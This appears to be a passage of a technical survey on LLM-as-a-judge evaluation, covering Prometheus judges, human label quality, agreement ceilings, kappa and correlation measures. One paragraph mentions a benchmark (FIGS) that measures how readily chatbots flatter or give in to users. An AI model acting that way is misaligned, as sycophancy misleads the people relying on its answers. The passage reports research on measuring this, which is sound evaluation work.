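With 0.897 and 0.882, the right-hand side is 0.58. If both figures were calculated from the same human scores, the two models' correlation on the 45 answers was at least 0.58, well above the 0.473 for all of MT-Bench. The 45 answers were probably easier to agree on than the full set, which includes coding and mathematics, though some of the difference could be due to chance.

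Kim and colleagues suggest another reason for the lower correlation. The training instructions were long and detailed, such as a city planner's request for new ideas about traffic and pollution, while the benchmark questions tended to be short. The correlation was also lower on Vicuna Bench (0.466) and on FLASK (0.467), a set of model answers rated on 12 broad criteria.

The third row covers a different task, predicting the labelers' votes. Prometheus scored each answer separately, without a reference, and the answer with the higher score counted as its prediction. Random guessing would have been right 34.3% of the time, and Llama-2-Chat was right 52.3% of the time before any training as a judge. Training on the Feedback Collection added about 5 points, so most of Prometheus's ability to predict votes was already present in Llama-2-Chat.

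Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) independently tested Prometheus and three other trained judges in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. On the MT-Bench votes, Prometheus was right 53.2% of the time, against 66.9% for a newer version of GPT-4. To check whether Prometheus used the criterion it was given, they replaced its standard prompt with one written specifically for factual accuracy or toxicity. Its accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is a serious weakness in a judge whose main claimed advantage is applying custom criteria, although these were yes-or-no tasks unlike those in its training.

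Prometheus, which had learned only to score one answer at a time, also failed when Huang and colleagues asked it to compare two answers directly. On one test set it was right 25% of the time, which rose to 54% when it scored the answers separately.

### Prometheus 2: merging two judges

In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) set out to build a judge for both direct assessment and pairwise comparison. They already had five graded answers to each of 20,000 instructions. Five answers make ten pairs, so this gave them 200,000 pairs, and they took the higher-scored answer in each as the winner. GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two answers. The resulting dataset is called the Preference Collection, but its winners come from GPT-4's target scores, not human choices. Five annotators checked the feedback for 200 of the pairs and found that it nearly always fit the verdict and the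 criterion.

The obvious next step would have been to train one model on both datasets. The researchers instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on each dataset, and merged them. The simplest way to merge is to average the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior:

θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

θ_d is the weights of the direct-assessment judge, θ_p is the weights of the pairwise judge, and α is the share given to the first. If a weight is 0.20 in one judge and 0.30 in the other, an α of 0.5 makes it 0.25 in the merged model. The final models used a variant, DARE-linear, which first drops a random part of the changes training made to each judge's weights and scales up the rest. In tests on the smaller model, DARE-linear did only slightly better than plain averaging.

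The researchers did this with Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, two open models from the French company Mistral. The table below shows the comparison for Mixtral. The first column of results averages three direct-assessment tests, and the second averages three sets of human choices, including the MT-Bench votes.

| Training of Mixtral-8x7B | Correlation with GPT-4 | Agreement with human choices | MT-Bench votes only |
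|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.541 | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| One format only | 0.625 | 75.4% | 66.3% |
| Both formats together | 0.595 | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| Each format separately, then merged | 0.670 | 79.2% | 72.0% |

Merging beat joint training in every column. Merging two judges trained on the same format with different random seeds brought no improvement on average, so the gain didn't come simply from combining two models. Kim and colleagues say they can't fully explain why merging works. Their best guess is that the two formats are similar enough to be compatible but still teach different things.

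On the MT-Bench votes, though, the merged judge was only half a point better than Mixtral with no judge training. Training on GPT-4's pairs alone lowered agreement with the voters by 5 points, and merging did little more than reverse that loss. Mistral-7B gained much more, rising from 63.8% to 70.8%. The untrained models also often failed to give a verdict in the required form, and the researchers reran them until they did, so these percentages leave out a practical benefit of training.

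### Tests against people and tests against GPT-4

GPT-4 wrote the training data for both generations of Prometheus and supplied the labels for some of the tests. The larger Prometheus 2 model's results depend heavily on who supplied the labels.

| Test | Source of labels | Prometheus 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK scores | People | 0.555 | 0.679 |
| BiGGen Bench scores | People | 0.472 | 0.599 |
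| MT-Bench votes, ties excluded | People | 72.0% | 79.9% |
| HHH Alignment choices | People | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J Eval choices, ties excluded | People | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Feedback Bench scores | GPT-4 | 0.898 | 0.753 |
| Preference Bench choices | GPT-4 | 90.7% | 85.5% |

Prometheus 2 beat GPT-4 on both tests with GPT-4's labels and lost on all five with human labels. The one exception, which is not in the table, was Auto-J Eval with ties included, where Prometheus 2 led by 58.4% to 52.8%. GPT-4 could lose at predicting its own labels because they were the scores it had aimed for when writing the answers, and Prometheus 2 had been trained on thousands of similar answers.

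Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier that writes no feedback, on the same kind of data as the first Prometheus. It reached a correlation of 0.835 on Feedback Bench, close to Prometheus's 0.864 and well above GPT-4's 0.742. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a model judges well in general.

The FLASK result is the best evidence that the second generation improved. Prometheus 2's scores had a correlation of 0.555 with human scores, compared with 0.449 for the first Prometheus and 0.679 for GPT-4, so it closed nearly half the gap. The 2,000 answers tested were to only 200 questions, so the confidence interval for Prometheus 2 is wider than the roughly 0.52 to 0.58 that independent answers would give. Prometheus 2 also needed reference answers to do this well. Without them, its correlation fell to 0.411, not far above untrained Mixtral's 0.377,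 while GPT-4's fell only to 0.616.

On the MT-Bench votes, Prometheus 2 did much better than two reward models, UltraRM and PairRM, which scored 56% and 59%, not far above chance. Both reward models had scored about 84% on HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model that does well on one set of human choices can evidently do little better than chance on another.

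A developer can validate a cheap judge against an expensive one that other researchers have already compared with people, but only if the agreement at each step is very high. On FLASK, Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.659 with GPT-4, and GPT-4 had one of 0.679 with people. By the earlier formula, these two numbers alone would allow Prometheus 2's correlation with people to be anywhere from −0.10 to almost 1. It was 0.555, but finding that out required comparing its scores with human ones. If both correlations had been 0.95, the minimum would have been about 0.81. Agreement with GPT-4 is useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether a cheaper model would reproduce GPT-4's scores.

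### The open judges that came next

Later open judges mostly learned to reason before giving a verdict. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models at Meta by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for picking the better of two answers. The 22,000 training pairs were synthetic. In each pair, the worse answer was either a reply to a distorted version of a chat prompt or a wrong solution to a mathematics problem.

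They then tested the judges on about 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena and on 12,700 pairs in which one answer was objectively correct.

| Model | Human votes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, before training | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1-70B, after training | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model | 68.0% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a reward model | 68.3% | 66.7% |

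Training made J1-70B much better at recognizing correct answers but hardly changed how well it predicted votes. The smaller J1-8B gained about 4 points at predicting votes, from 56.4% to 60.3%. Prometheus 2 had also shown a large gain for the small model and almost none for the large one. Judge training of this kind seems to help a weak model catch up with what a stronger one can already do.

FARE is a more recent family of judges from Salesforce, trained on 2.5 million examples. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that the 20-billion-parameter version picked the correct answer in 74.4% of the same kind of pairs, slightly more than J1-70B. But a larger general-purpose open model, gpt-oss-120B, reached 77.8% with no judge training, and GPT-5 reached 87.0%. The main FARE results concern correctness and reasoning, so they provide little evidence of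 how well FARE predicts human preferences.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison on human labels. It covers 50 open judges, including two Prometheus models and several newer specialized ones. On average, the judges matched 62.6% of the MT-Bench labels, or 69.7% when the researchers averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers. On Arena votes, the averages were 56.6% and 61.6%. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that two people agree 64.6% of the time on MT-Bench. That is close to the level Zheng and colleagues found with ties included, so it may not be a fair comparison for judges that always pick a winner. Citing another of their studies, Mukherjee and Sitaram also warn that judges can agree closely with one another but much less with people.

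Many researchers who want a judge with fixed weights now prompt a general open model. Some of these models match human labels nearly as often as the best closed models do. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, on overall quality and four narrower criteria. The open model Qwen3-32B matched 60.4% of the judgments, against 65.6% for GPT-5 and 68.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages are hard to interpret, because always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0%. On safety, for example, annotators called 95% of the pairs a tie.

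Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "A", "B" and "tie", is more informative here. Qwen3-32B scored 46.5 and GPT-5 scored 46.8, both far above the 28.3 for always giving the most common verdict. On overall quality alone, Qwen3-32B had the highest score of the 12 judges. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that judges could write explanations that fully supported their verdicts even when people disagreed with them, so a coherent explanation can't replace a human label.

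Other researchers have checked general open models against people on their own tasks. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of how readily chatbots flatter users or give in to them, uses GLM-5.3-Flash because a company can't change or withdraw it, which is also why Kim and colleagues built Prometheus. On five of the benchmark's rules, GLM and people agreed 80% to 98% of the time about whether the rule applied, while two people agreed with each other 73% to 92% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared judges with three annotators per answer and found that the judges most like a typical annotator included models of 30 to 72 billion parameters, so the largest model isn't always necessary.

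*MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark for models that read long documents with images, compared Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.2 as judges with human annotations of the same 160 cases. Both judges agreed well with the annotators and ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. But Qwen's correctness scores were 4.3 points higher on average than GPT-5.2's, so a team that switched from GPT-5.2 to Qwen partway through a project could mistake the higher scores for progress.

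## Choosing human labels and finding the agreement they allow

An agreement rate depends on the human labels as much as on the judge. A developer who collects new labels has to decide who votes, on which prompts, how many people see each pair, and whether they can call a tie. These decisions also affect the human ceiling, the highest agreement with individual raters that any judge could reach.

### Who votes, and on which prompts

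The people judging the models should resemble those whose preferences the score will stand for. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) collected 119,890 judgments of 28 models from 23,404 people and found that demographic groups ranked the models differently. An overall ranking therefore depends partly on the mix of people in the sample.

Experts and ordinary raters sometimes agree on most labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had German-speaking crowdworkers label TikTok content for hate speech and an expert relabel 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. This is less reassuring for a task like finding a bug in a program, where most of a crowd could miss the same error.

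Labelers usually judge answers to someone else's question, so they have to guess what that person wanted. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoided this by having 87 people judge answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, only one answer drew on the user's personal details. An LLM judge that could read the same details matched the users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. The automatic evaluators chose the personalized answer far more often than the users did, a mistake that outside labelers might also have made.

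People agree much more on some subjects than on others. In the hate-speech study, two raters agreed on 56% to 69% of items about contested topics and on more than 90% of clear-cut ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labeling studies with LLMs. Agreement among people, corrected for chance, averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with the more reliable labels and 0.28 in the other seven. For every model but the oldest, agreement with people was between 0.47 and 0.64 in the first group and between 0.29 and 0.44 in the second. A judge that scored 0.40 would be below the human average in the first group and above it in the second. Developers therefore need to measure human agreement on the prompts they plan to use.

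### How many raters, and whether they can call a tie

Collecting one vote per pair covers the most pairs for the money, but it can't show how often people disagree. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, 2025) examined this trade-off with a simulator based on five real datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensive content. The Decoder reported that the usual one to five raters per item were often too few for reproducible comparisons between models. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item increases further when the calculation accounts for each rater's habits, rising from 9 to 20 in one toxicity dataset.

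An LLM judge's uncertainty is a poor substitute for more human raters. On MT-Bench comparisons with several votes, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found at best a weak correlation between how unsure the judge was and how much people disagreed.

As on MT-Bench, much of the disagreement among raters is about ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had five people compare 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The researchers had dropped a sixth annotator who agreed less with the rest. Dropping such an annotator makes the labels more consistent, but it can remove a minority taste that real users share. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict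 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time.

Without a tie option, annotators who have no preference must pick a side, and their labels look the same as strong preferences. Adding the option makes the labels depend partly on how readily each person uses it. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offered 32 trained annotators a neutral option on equal terms with the other two. They chose it for 44% of pairs when judging harmlessness and 31% when judging helpfulness. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who chose neutral often on one tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). It helps to define a tie in the instructions and to record whether each preference was strong or slight.

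### Calculating the human ceiling

Suppose a comparison has two possible verdicts, and each rater independently picks the majority's verdict with probability q. Two raters agree when both pick it or both miss it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For the MT-Bench labelers' 81% agreement on first turns, solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.81 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.894

A judge that always predicted the majority label would therefore match a randomly chosen rater 89.4% of the time. No judge could do better without being given that rater's identity.

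The same reasoning gives an estimate of how often GPT-4 matched the majority. If that probability is m, GPT-4 agrees with a rater when both match the majority or both miss it:

0.85 = m × 0.894 + (1 − m) × 0.106

This gives an m of about 0.94. GPT-4 could thus agree with people more often than they agreed with each other just by making fewer mistakes than one person. The hate-speech expert shows the same pattern, with an average kappa of 0.65 with individual crowdworkers, compared with 0.47 between crowdworkers.

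The 81% has a margin of error of at least 3.5 points. That error alone means the ceiling could be anywhere from 87% to 92%, and GPT-4's match with the majority anywhere from 92% to 97%.

The calculation also assumes that every comparison is equally hard. Suppose instead that the better answer is obvious to everyone in 62% of comparisons and that people split evenly on the other 38%. Two raters would still agree 81% of the time (0.62 + 0.38 × 0.5), but a perfect judge would match a random rater no more often than that. For any mix of easy and hard comparisons that gives 81% agreement between raters, the ceiling is between 81% and 89.4%. For MT-Bench it is probably well below 89.4%, since GPT-4 matched the labelers much less often when the two models being compared were close in quality.

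The 94% estimate is also unreliable when some comparisons are harder than others. Where people split nearly evenly, a judge that sides with the minority agrees with individuals almost as often as one that sides with the majority. Its agreement with individuals is therefore weak evidence of how often it misses the majority.

Difficulty also affects how many raters are worth paying for. When q is 0.894, the majority of three raters matches the wider majority 97% of the time, and the majority of five matches it 99% of the time. On a close pair where two people agree only 55% of the time, q is about 0.66, and the figures drop to 73% and 78%. A developer could start with three votes per pair and spend the rest of the budget on more votes for the pairs where those three disagree.

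Even widely used data can have a low ceiling on accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. By the same formula, a model that always predicted the majority preference would match about 75% of individual labels. A reward model that matches 74% of those labels might have little left to learn from them.

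### When raters want different things

The formula treats every vote against the majority as a random error. One pair in a public dataset asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Suppose 60% of people always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Two people chosen at random would then agree 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time, and the formula would give a ceiling of 60%.

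That number is right for a judge that gives everyone the same verdict. But none of the raters has made a mistake, and a judge that knew each person's taste could match all of them. Adding raters would make the developer more certain that most users prefer the short answer, but the same 40% of users would still get the answer they like less every time.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied how common such disagreement is, using individual annotators' votes on 10,000 pairs of answers from MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, with three to five. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless all of them had at most a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so it would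 overstate how much annotators agreed.

The researchers then classified the causes of disagreement by hand in small samples, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and vague prompts to 20% and 22%. One vague prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt. Errors in the answers, which people may notice or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%. These shares are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of about 0.6), but they suggest that carelessness doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

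An LLM judge named a winner in 74% of diverging MultiPref pairs and in 73% of pairs on which people agreed, so its verdicts showed little sign of separating the two. Such a judge can also penalize a model for asking what the user meant by a vague prompt, which a developer might want it to do. Zhang and colleagues found six cases in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, where a model asked for clarification, and the model lost in five of them.

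Reward models had the same problem. Those trained in the usual way on MultiPref were slightly worse than chance at flagging the pairs on which people strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained another version to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score instead of a single number. It picked the preferred answer as often as the standard models did, about 66% of the time, and scored 0.62 at flagging disagreement, where 0.5 is chance.

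A developer could try to predict each person's verdict separately, as He et al. did. Each annotator judged 100 pairs from HH-RLHF for a given task. The researchers gave LLMs up to eight of a person's judgments as examples and had the models predict 60 others, with neutral as a third option. With no examples, the models were right 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. The setup the researchers recommend, which used eight examples and the person's spoken reasons for them, reached 58% on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness.

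Some of the gain came from using the person's own examples, since examples from a different annotator gave results 3 to 4 points worse. But the predictions did not reliably beat a rule that always guessed the person's most frequent label. In the roughly one-fifth of cases where a person disagreed with the majority, the models averaged 37% and 36%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. It is also unclear how much better the models could have done, because He and colleagues never asked the annotators to judge the same pairs again to see how often they would match their own earlier verdicts.

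### When a rater could accept either label

Two people can also give different labels while holding the same view. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes items for which a single rater considers more than one label reasonable. For example, a comment may be toxic if the writer meant it seriously but not if it was a joke between friends. When the form allows only "yes" or "no", the rater has to pick one, and the label doesn't show that they would have accepted the other.

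Suppose people and a judge both rate the same 30% of comments as open to either reading. If people label these comments "not toxic" and the judge labels them "toxic", they will disagree on 30% of the labels even though they rated every comment the same way. Another judge could match the people's labels better just by labeling ambiguous comments "not toxic".

Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't tell from forced choices how many raters would have accepted both labels, unless the instructions specify what to do in that case. In their experiments on 11 tasks, such as rating fluency and toxicity, a judge chosen the usual way, by its agreement with forced choices, performed as much as 31% worse than the judge chosen by their method. In the toxicity task, the best judge ranked second to last by the usual method.

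The size of that effect is uncertain because the researchers measured which labels the judges would accept but had no such data for people, so they tried a range of values. The remedy takes little enough effort to be worth using anyway. Developers can add a "maybe" or "tie" option and define when to use it. If they already have forced-choice labels, they can ask raters to mark every acceptable option on a subset. In the simulations, marking about 100 items worked almost as well as marking the whole set.

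### Labels without a settled preference

The arguments about taste and indeterminacy assume that raters have views and that labels record them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and Philip Converse found in 1964 that answers to some political questions were close to random when researchers asked the same people again later. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, a person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, or misunderstands the task. If many labels arise in these ways, a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that its verdicts reflect what people want.

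In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, one annotator saw the same exchange of "Hello" and a friendly greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another annotator gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model a score of 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. These percentages apply only to cases selected for inconsistency, and the researchers inferred the causes largely from the content. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between two prompts with the same meaning, but this figure comes from only three pairs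 of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency would not average out like random noise. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Consistent annotators may give higher ratings partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers say they don't know whether removing the inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

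They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that choosing between two answers can be easier than rating one on an abstract scale. Their data therefore give less reason to doubt an MT-Bench vote on a math question than ratings of harm or political neutrality.

In Wu's study, fifty people chose between two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, however, they were shown the answer they had rejected and told they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of these trials. One participant had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

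This is good evidence that a rater's explanation can't confirm that a label reflects a settled preference, but weaker evidence that the first choice was arbitrary. People may choose for a real reason, then forget the details of two unfamiliar texts and trust what they read on the page.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a more direct method, a retest in which ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If the ceiling formula also applies to one person voting twice, the 68% rate means that a perfect predictor of someone's usual choice would match any single vote about 80% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and participants could also call a tie the second time.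 But they were judging answers to their own questions, where their preferences are likely to be most settled.

### Whether pooled votes still predict later choices

A defender of human labels can reply that developers rarely need each vote to be meaningful. Suppose 80% of voters choose at random and the other 20% all prefer answer A. A's expected share is 60%, and A will lead in about 97% of samples of 100 votes. The pooled result would predict what later voters choose, even though most individual labels carry no information.

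The rankings from Arena's reward model closely matched those from later live votes, which supports this reply for whole models. For individual pairs, the closest evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose reward model learned from some participants' votes and then predicted other people's strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy. However, the test covered only 291 strong-preference pairs and did not check what people chose later.

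The reply fails if the voters without a preference all respond to the same irrelevant feature. If the 80% click on the longer answer, and that is B, then B gets 80% of the votes. Later voters on the same site will do the same, so the prediction will succeed even though people with a preference would not choose B. Correctly predicting more votes of the same kind therefore can't settle the dispute.

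A better test would have the same people judge the same pairs of answers again days later, with the order reversed and the question reworded. It would also record a choice with consequences, such as which answer a new group of users keeps for their own work. The results would differ depending on which of the possible explanations is correct.

| What is behind the votes | Same person, later retest | Two different people | Prediction of the choice with consequences |
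|---|---|---|---|
| A shared preference with some noise | Mostly agree | Mostly agree | Good |
| Stable but different tastes | Mostly agree | Often disagree | Good for the overall split, poor for individuals |
| A reaction to layout or wording | Agree less once these change | May agree on the original form | Poor |
| No preference | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |

The retest can be small. Repeating 100 pairs would estimate how often people agree with their own earlier votes to within about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish a rate of 90% from one near chance. The choice with consequences is harder to arrange, but it would show whether the votes predict anything other than how people will vote again.

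## Calculating agreement and deciding whether a judge can replace an annotator

With human labels in hand, a developer has to turn the matches and mismatches into a number and decide whether the number is good enough. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two raters who vote at random still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

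### Kappa for the MT-Bench votes

If A, B and tie are equally common, random raters match a third of the time. GPT-4's 66% three-way agreement with the MT-Bench labelers then gives

(0.66 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.49

Without ties there are only two verdicts, so chance agreement is 50%, and GPT-4's 85% gives

(0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

On a widely used scale from 1977, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", so GPT-4's agreement is moderate or substantial depending on whether ties are included. For first-turn agreement between two labelers, the same calculation gives 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without.

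The assumption that labels are equally common holds up well here. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses the actual labels to calculate agreement among three experts on 120 MT-Bench comparisons. The experts agreed 66% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two raters) of 0.49.

In real data, chance agreement is the judge's share of A verdicts times the human share, plus the same products for B and for ties. People called 95% of pairs a tie for safety in PRIMEAPE. A judge that called ties just as often, but at random, would match them about 90% of the time, so a judge with 92% agreement would have a kappa of only 0.17.

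The order of the answers can also make kappa meaningless. RewardBench, a set of pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, lists the chosen answer first. If a tester keeps that order, every correct label is "A". Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and kappa is 0 even for a judge that is right 95% of the time. Norman and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the answers within each pair.

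### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Their study, "Reliability without Validity", collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. It used MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench. The 350 items in JudgeBench are labeled by which answer is objectively correct, not which one people prefer. These are the results for six of the judges. The agreement figures exclude human ties.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
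|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.45 | 75.1% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |

On MT-Bench, the best of the 21 judges only matched the 85% agreement that GPT-4 reached in 2023. The judges' kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa nearly doubled on JudgeBench but barely changed on MT-Bench.

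The most likely reason is that MT-Bench leaves little room for judges to improve their scores. Agreement between two labelers has a kappa of only about 0.45 to 0.50, and a better judge can't predict disagreements that depend on who voted. JudgeBench has a right answer for each item, so better reasoning can still raise a judge's score.

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th and 5th. These changes in rank overstate the differences because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together. The judges ranked 5th to 15th are all within 0.03 of each other, about the margin of error for a single judge on 2,391 comparisons. The differences on JudgeBench are much too large to be chance, even with 350 items. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least one set of preference labels and one set of correctness labels. For a developer who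 wants to predict preferences, a high JudgeBench score can't replace the test on preference labels.

The researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several other models so that the judges would be comparable and their verdicts would not be cut off. Developers often leave reasoning on, so the results may understate what these models can do, particularly on mathematics and coding.

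### Why 85% agreement came with a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance correction, with chance agreement at one third. But the formula gives

(0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.775

Chance agreement would have to be about 71% to bring 85% down to 0.48.

By the paper's own definitions, the two numbers seem to describe different sets of comparisons. The agreement figure leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa uses the full set of human labels. The other two benchmarks offer a way to check this, because they have no human ties. Rearranging the definition of kappa shows how large the gap should be if chance correction is the only cause:

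agreement − kappa = (1 − agreement) × chance / (1 − chance)

The table applies this to the average agreement of the 21 judges. It uses a chance agreement of one half for the first two benchmarks, and both one third and one half for MT-Bench.

| Benchmark | Average agreement | Gap expected from chance correction | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
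| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 8.5 or 16.9 points | 38.6 points |

Chance correction accounts for nearly all of the gap on the benchmarks without human ties, but less than half of it on MT-Bench. The rest of the MT-Bench gap probably comes from restoring the ties. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a three-way agreement of about 65%, almost exactly GPT-4's level in 2023.

The small remaining gaps on the other two benchmarks may have a similar cause. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower kappa. If both figures cover the same verdicts and the two labels are about equally common, the judge with higher agreement should also have the higher kappa. The mismatch could arise if the judge's ties, or answers the software couldn't read, counted toward kappa but not toward agreement.

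Norman and colleagues are still right that developers should report kappa. But the warning that 85% agreement "really" means a kappa of 0.48 confuses the correction for chance with the correction for ties, and a reader who applied it to a test without ties would mark a good judge down far too much. Developers could avoid this confusion by reporting three-way agreement and tie-excluded agreement, each with its own kappa.

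### What correlations detect and miss

Basic kappa treats a one-point disagreement the same as a nine-point one, so it is a poor fit for ratings from 1 to 10. Researchers usually report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against human scores. A rank correlation compares only the order in which the two sets of scores rank the items.

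Suppose people score five answers 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. One judge scores every answer two points higher, and another matches the human scores except that it swaps the top two.

| Measure | Two points too high | Top two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores | 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 2, 4, 5, 8, 7 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.74 | 0.96 |
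| Exact matches | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Both correlations are perfect for the judge that never gives the right score. A developer who only needs to pick the best answer can still use this judge, because it picks correctly and the other one doesn't. But it is unsuitable if the developer releases only answers that score at least 7, because an answer that people scored 5 would pass.

The table uses a version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that compares the variation between answers with the total variation, including any constant difference between raters. It therefore falls when one rater consistently scores higher than another. Reporting it next to a rank correlation shows whether a judge gets the order wrong or just uses the scale differently.

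### How the grading scale changes agreement

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the ICC to test whether the choice of scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs each scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on every scale. The items came in equal numbers from six datasets, including MT-Bench. If raters rescaled the same opinion to fit each range, the scale would make no difference.

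| Scale | Human–LLM ICC, all 150 items | Human–LLM ICC, MT-Bench items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 scale had the highest agreement overall, while the 0-to-10 scale had the highest on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench result is weak evidence for any scale because it is based on 25 items. An ICC of 0.517 from so few items has a 95% interval of very roughly 0.15 to 0.76.

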